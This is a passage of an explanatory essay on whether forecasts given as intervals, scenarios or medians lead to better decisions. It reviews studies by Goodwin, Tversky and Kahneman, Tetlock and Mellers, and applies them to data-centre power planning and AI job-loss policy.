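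These experiments compared intervals with single figures and did not test scenarios. Weather forecasters also get daily feedback, so they can correct intervals that are too narrow. An overconfident AI forecast might also make readers more decisive about the wrong plan.

### Scenarios shown alongside data

The closest test of scenarios in a capacity decision comes from *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019). In the experiment, 68 business students saw charts of 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets. For each product, they forecast the next week's demand, estimated the chance that the outcome would be within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to make. Some students saw only the charts. The others also read a short optimistic scenario and a short pessimistic one for each product, written in either mild or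 strong language.

The researchers had generated the demand figures by adding random variation to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

The students given scenarios made worse forecasts and worse production decisions. The scenarios didn't make them less overconfident either. In every group, the students' answers implied a standard deviation of about 5 or 6 units, but the true figure was 12.5 for some products and 25 for others.

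Goodwin and colleagues think students paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest data and discounted the other. For every 10 units by which the last week's demand was above average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 11 units, and students with scenarios by about 15. Both groups overreacted slightly more for the products with more random variation. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with a computer's and kept their other adjustments, the differences between the groups' decisions were no longer statistically significant.

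This is a small study of students, and its design favours the group without scenarios. Demand had no real trend, so nothing in the scenarios could improve a forecast. Scenarios about AI may contain useful information, such as why a pause in large training runs might end. The latest data should also get more weight when growth shocks last for years. But the result shows that two opposing scenarios don't automatically balance each other.

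Seeing both a best-case and a worst-case scenario can also lead people to make more extreme forecasts than seeing only one. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) found this in two other experiments, which asked people to forecast product demand and a stock market index on the assumption that one of the scenarios came true. This matters for the regret rule because its answer depends on the extremes. If seeing both scenarios moved the planner's figures from 5 and 20 GW to 4 and 24 GW, the recommended capacity would rise from 16.25 to 19 GW without any new evidence about demand.

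### Detailed stories and inflated probabilities

Stories can also affect how likely people think an event is. In 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

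The same thing happened with 245 students. Those who considered a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people gave it a 2.2% chance. Those who considered an earthquake in California that caused such a flood gave it 3.1%.

A commenter on the online essay *Burdensome Details* objects that the scenario gave forecasters useful information by mentioning an invasion of Poland. Someone who hadn't thought of an invasion could reasonably consider a suspension more likely after reading that an invasion was possible. On this view, the people who saw only the suspension made the mistake, because they failed to imagine how it could happen.

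New information could explain the forecasting results, since different people answered the two versions and nobody contradicted themselves. But Tversky and Kahneman also asked 147 students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. New information can't explain that, because each student answered both questions.

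Later studies mostly used descriptions of fictional people, not forecasts, and their results are less uniform. In 2021, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated an experiment from *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) and found the error with one description but not with another. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) found that rewards for correct answers slightly reduced the error across studies with 3,276 participants. The forecasting scenarios in the 1982 tests were only a sentence long, so those tests don't show how strongly a narrative as long as *AI 2027* affects its readers.

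Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, tested longer scenario exercises by asking political experts to imagine different ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average total for Canada was 158%.

Dividing every probability by 1.58 would make the total 100% but wouldn't necessarily remove the distortion. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 25% chance of breaking up and a 75% chance of staying together. After imagining four ways it could break up, the expert gives each of them 20% and leaves the chance of staying together at 75%, for a total of 155%. Dividing by 1.55 makes the chance of a break-up 52%, more than twice the original figure, even though the expert has learned no new facts about Canada.

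The effect was strongest among specialists in the topic who were also "foxes", Tetlock's term for open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but hedgehogs were quicker to dismiss the imagined futures. LeCompte, in a review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that scenarios inflated probabilities more when they were more detailed and when they described change rather than continuity.

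The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, so the exercises made their forecasts less accurate. LeCompte calls this evidence limited, and it covers only two topics. An exercise that makes dramatic change seem likelier will look bad whenever the change doesn't happen. Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty was decided by about one percentage point, and a different result might have made the same exercise look helpful.

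### When scenario thinking helped

A larger experiment found that some scenario training improves forecasts. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The first-year results cover 1,593 volunteers and 85 questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

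Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). A 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Among volunteers who worked alone, forecasts made in a question's first week scored 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Across all volunteers and the whole year, scenario training was significantly better than none, and probability training was significantly better than scenario training.

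The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures, but also to avoid the error seen in Tetlock's exercises, where probabilities added up to more than 100%. The experiment can't show which part of the advice helped. The questions also stayed open for an average of only 102 days, so the result may not apply to forecasts of data-centre demand in 2030.

Analysts can also correct inconsistent probabilities afterwards. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* tested a well-known method for weighing competing hypotheses and found that it didn't make intelligence analysts more accurate. Adjusting their probabilities to be consistent and then averaging across analysts reduced the mean error by 61%. An organisation could therefore let its staff imagine many futures and calculate the final probabilities in a separate step.

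### Users who look only at the middle

Many users may not consider the outer scenarios. According to the National Research Council, population forecasters have often complained that people use the medium projection and ignore the high and low variants. Some forecasters blame users' lack of sophistication, but the council puts more of the blame on the variants, because nobody can give them a consistent probability.

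These are forecasters' impressions, not measurements of what users do, and there are exceptions. The council praises the US Social Security Administration's actuaries for calculating the pension system's finances under every variant. Many climate researchers treated the highest emissions pathway, rather than a middle one, as the expected future. A scenario's label, such as "Base Case" or "business as usual", may influence users more than its position in the range.

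In the example, a planner who uses only the middle scenario builds 10 GW. If the interval is calibrated, the expected cost is 11.1, about 22% more than with the best choice. An interval doesn't prevent this mistake, because it usually comes with a median that people can use on its own. A forecaster who knows the planner's costs could avoid the problem by also publishing the 75th percentile.

Forecasters can also leave out the middle scenario. Goodwin and colleagues did this in their experiment to get students to think about extreme demand, but the students still made worse decisions.

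### What scenario practitioners say

Scenario practitioners object that most of these experiments don't test what scenarios are meant to do, which is to help people notice more possibilities, understand what could cause them and prepare earlier. A manager who has thought through a power shortage may respond faster when one begins, even if the exercise made the manager's probability estimates less accurate.

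This is a reasonable objection to Tetlock's results, which are about probabilities. It applies less to the business students, because both their forecasts and their production decisions got worse.

Researchers have measured some of the claimed gains. LeCompte reports that experts who imagined how past events could have turned out differently remembered their own earlier forecasts more accurately, which could help an organisation learn from its mistakes. Goodwin and colleagues cite research in which people who wrote their own scenarios became less overconfident. If that result holds more widely, a government department may gain more from writing scenarios than from receiving a finished set.

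People's opinions of an exercise are much weaker evidence of whether it worked. The business students who read scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 on average for usefulness in making forecasts, even though the scenarios made their forecasts worse. Earlier experiments that Goodwin and colleagues review also found that scenarios made forecasters more confident without making them more accurate.

A government could measure preparedness directly by running a scenario exercise in a randomly chosen half of its departments, then comparing how quickly each half responded to later surprises. Serious surprises are rare, so the trial would need many departments or many years.

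fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* reviews the evidence for several ways of anticipating events. It finds robust support for human judgement forecasting, which means choosing skilled forecasters, training them and improving how they work together. Tetlock himself doesn't want to abandon scenarios. Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose using scenarios to describe plausible futures and probabilities to judge how likely they are.

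### Matching the format to the decision

How useful each format is depends on whether people will make the decision repeatedly, whether they can reverse it, and whether it depends on a quantity or an event.

| Decision | Repeated? | Reversible? | Depends on | Most useful format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying next month's electricity for a data centre | Yes | Mostly | A quantity | Interval |
| Building power plants for 2030 | Rarely | No | A quantity | Interval, with a test against more extreme scenarios |
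| Renting computing capacity in stages | Yes | Mostly | A quantity | Median, updated often |
| Preparing income support for workers replaced by AI | Rarely | Partly | An event | Scenarios to design it, a probability to decide whether to pay for it |

Intervals are most useful for repeated decisions because people can find out when the intervals are wrong. Suppose a buyer has used 20 monthly intervals, each labelled 80%, and only ten contained the outcome. If the intervals were calibrated and the months independent, ten or fewer would contain it about 0.3% of the time, so the buyer should widen them. A planner who builds once for 2030 sees only one outcome. If demand falls outside the planner's 80% interval of 5 to 20 GW, that is weak evidence that the interval was too narrow, because a miss would be only 2.5 times as likely if the interval really covered 50%.

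Some people doubt that a unique event can have a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that the answer depends on which other events we compare it with. Someone who accepts this reply may still not want to minimise expected cost in a one-off decision, because no later decisions will make up for a large loss. Building 16.25 GW instead of 14.4 GW adds only 0.3 to the expected cost if the forecast is calibrated, but reduces the loss at 20 GW of demand from 16.8 to 11.25. A utility that couldn't survive the larger loss might sensibly accept the higher expected cost.

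If people can change course later, a badly calibrated interval does less harm. The National Research Council gives the example of a school planner who rents extra classrooms instead of building them because future enrolment is uncertain. The power planner would likewise benefit from being able to add capacity once demand is clear. Suppose adding it later costs 1 extra unit per gigawatt and avoids a shortage that would have cost 3. Each gigawatt of building too little then costs the same as each gigawatt of building too much, so the planner should start with the median, 10 GW. With a calibrated forecast, the expected cost falls from 9.1 to 4.8 units, so the option is worth up to 4.3 units to the planner.

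The starting capacity would also be 10 GW if the interval covered only 50% of outcomes, because the median is the same. The planner would need to know the right width only to decide how much the option was worth. But power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so the option may exist only for smaller additions such as batteries or temporary generators.

When a decision depends on whether an event will happen or a claim is true, the planner needs to know whether the probability is above the level at which action becomes worthwhile. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, President Obama's advisers gave probabilities from about 35% to 95% that bin Laden was there, with a median of about 75%. In Tetlock's account, published by Edge (2015), Obama said it seemed like a coin flip. If a raid was worthwhile at any probability above 40%, the difference between 50% and 75%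 didn't matter. If the threshold was 60%, that difference would have changed the decision.

The median also does not show that some advisers were below either threshold. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, note a growing body of research against relying only on expected utility when people have several forecasts based on different assumptions. A decision-maker could instead ask which assumptions would change the decision and try to check those first.

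A government preparing for job losses from AI should ask forecasters for the probability of a broad event, such as a tenth of office workers losing their jobs within two years, rather than the probability of one detailed scenario for how that happens. The scenario can still help officials design the response by showing which workers would need support first and how quickly payments would have to begin.
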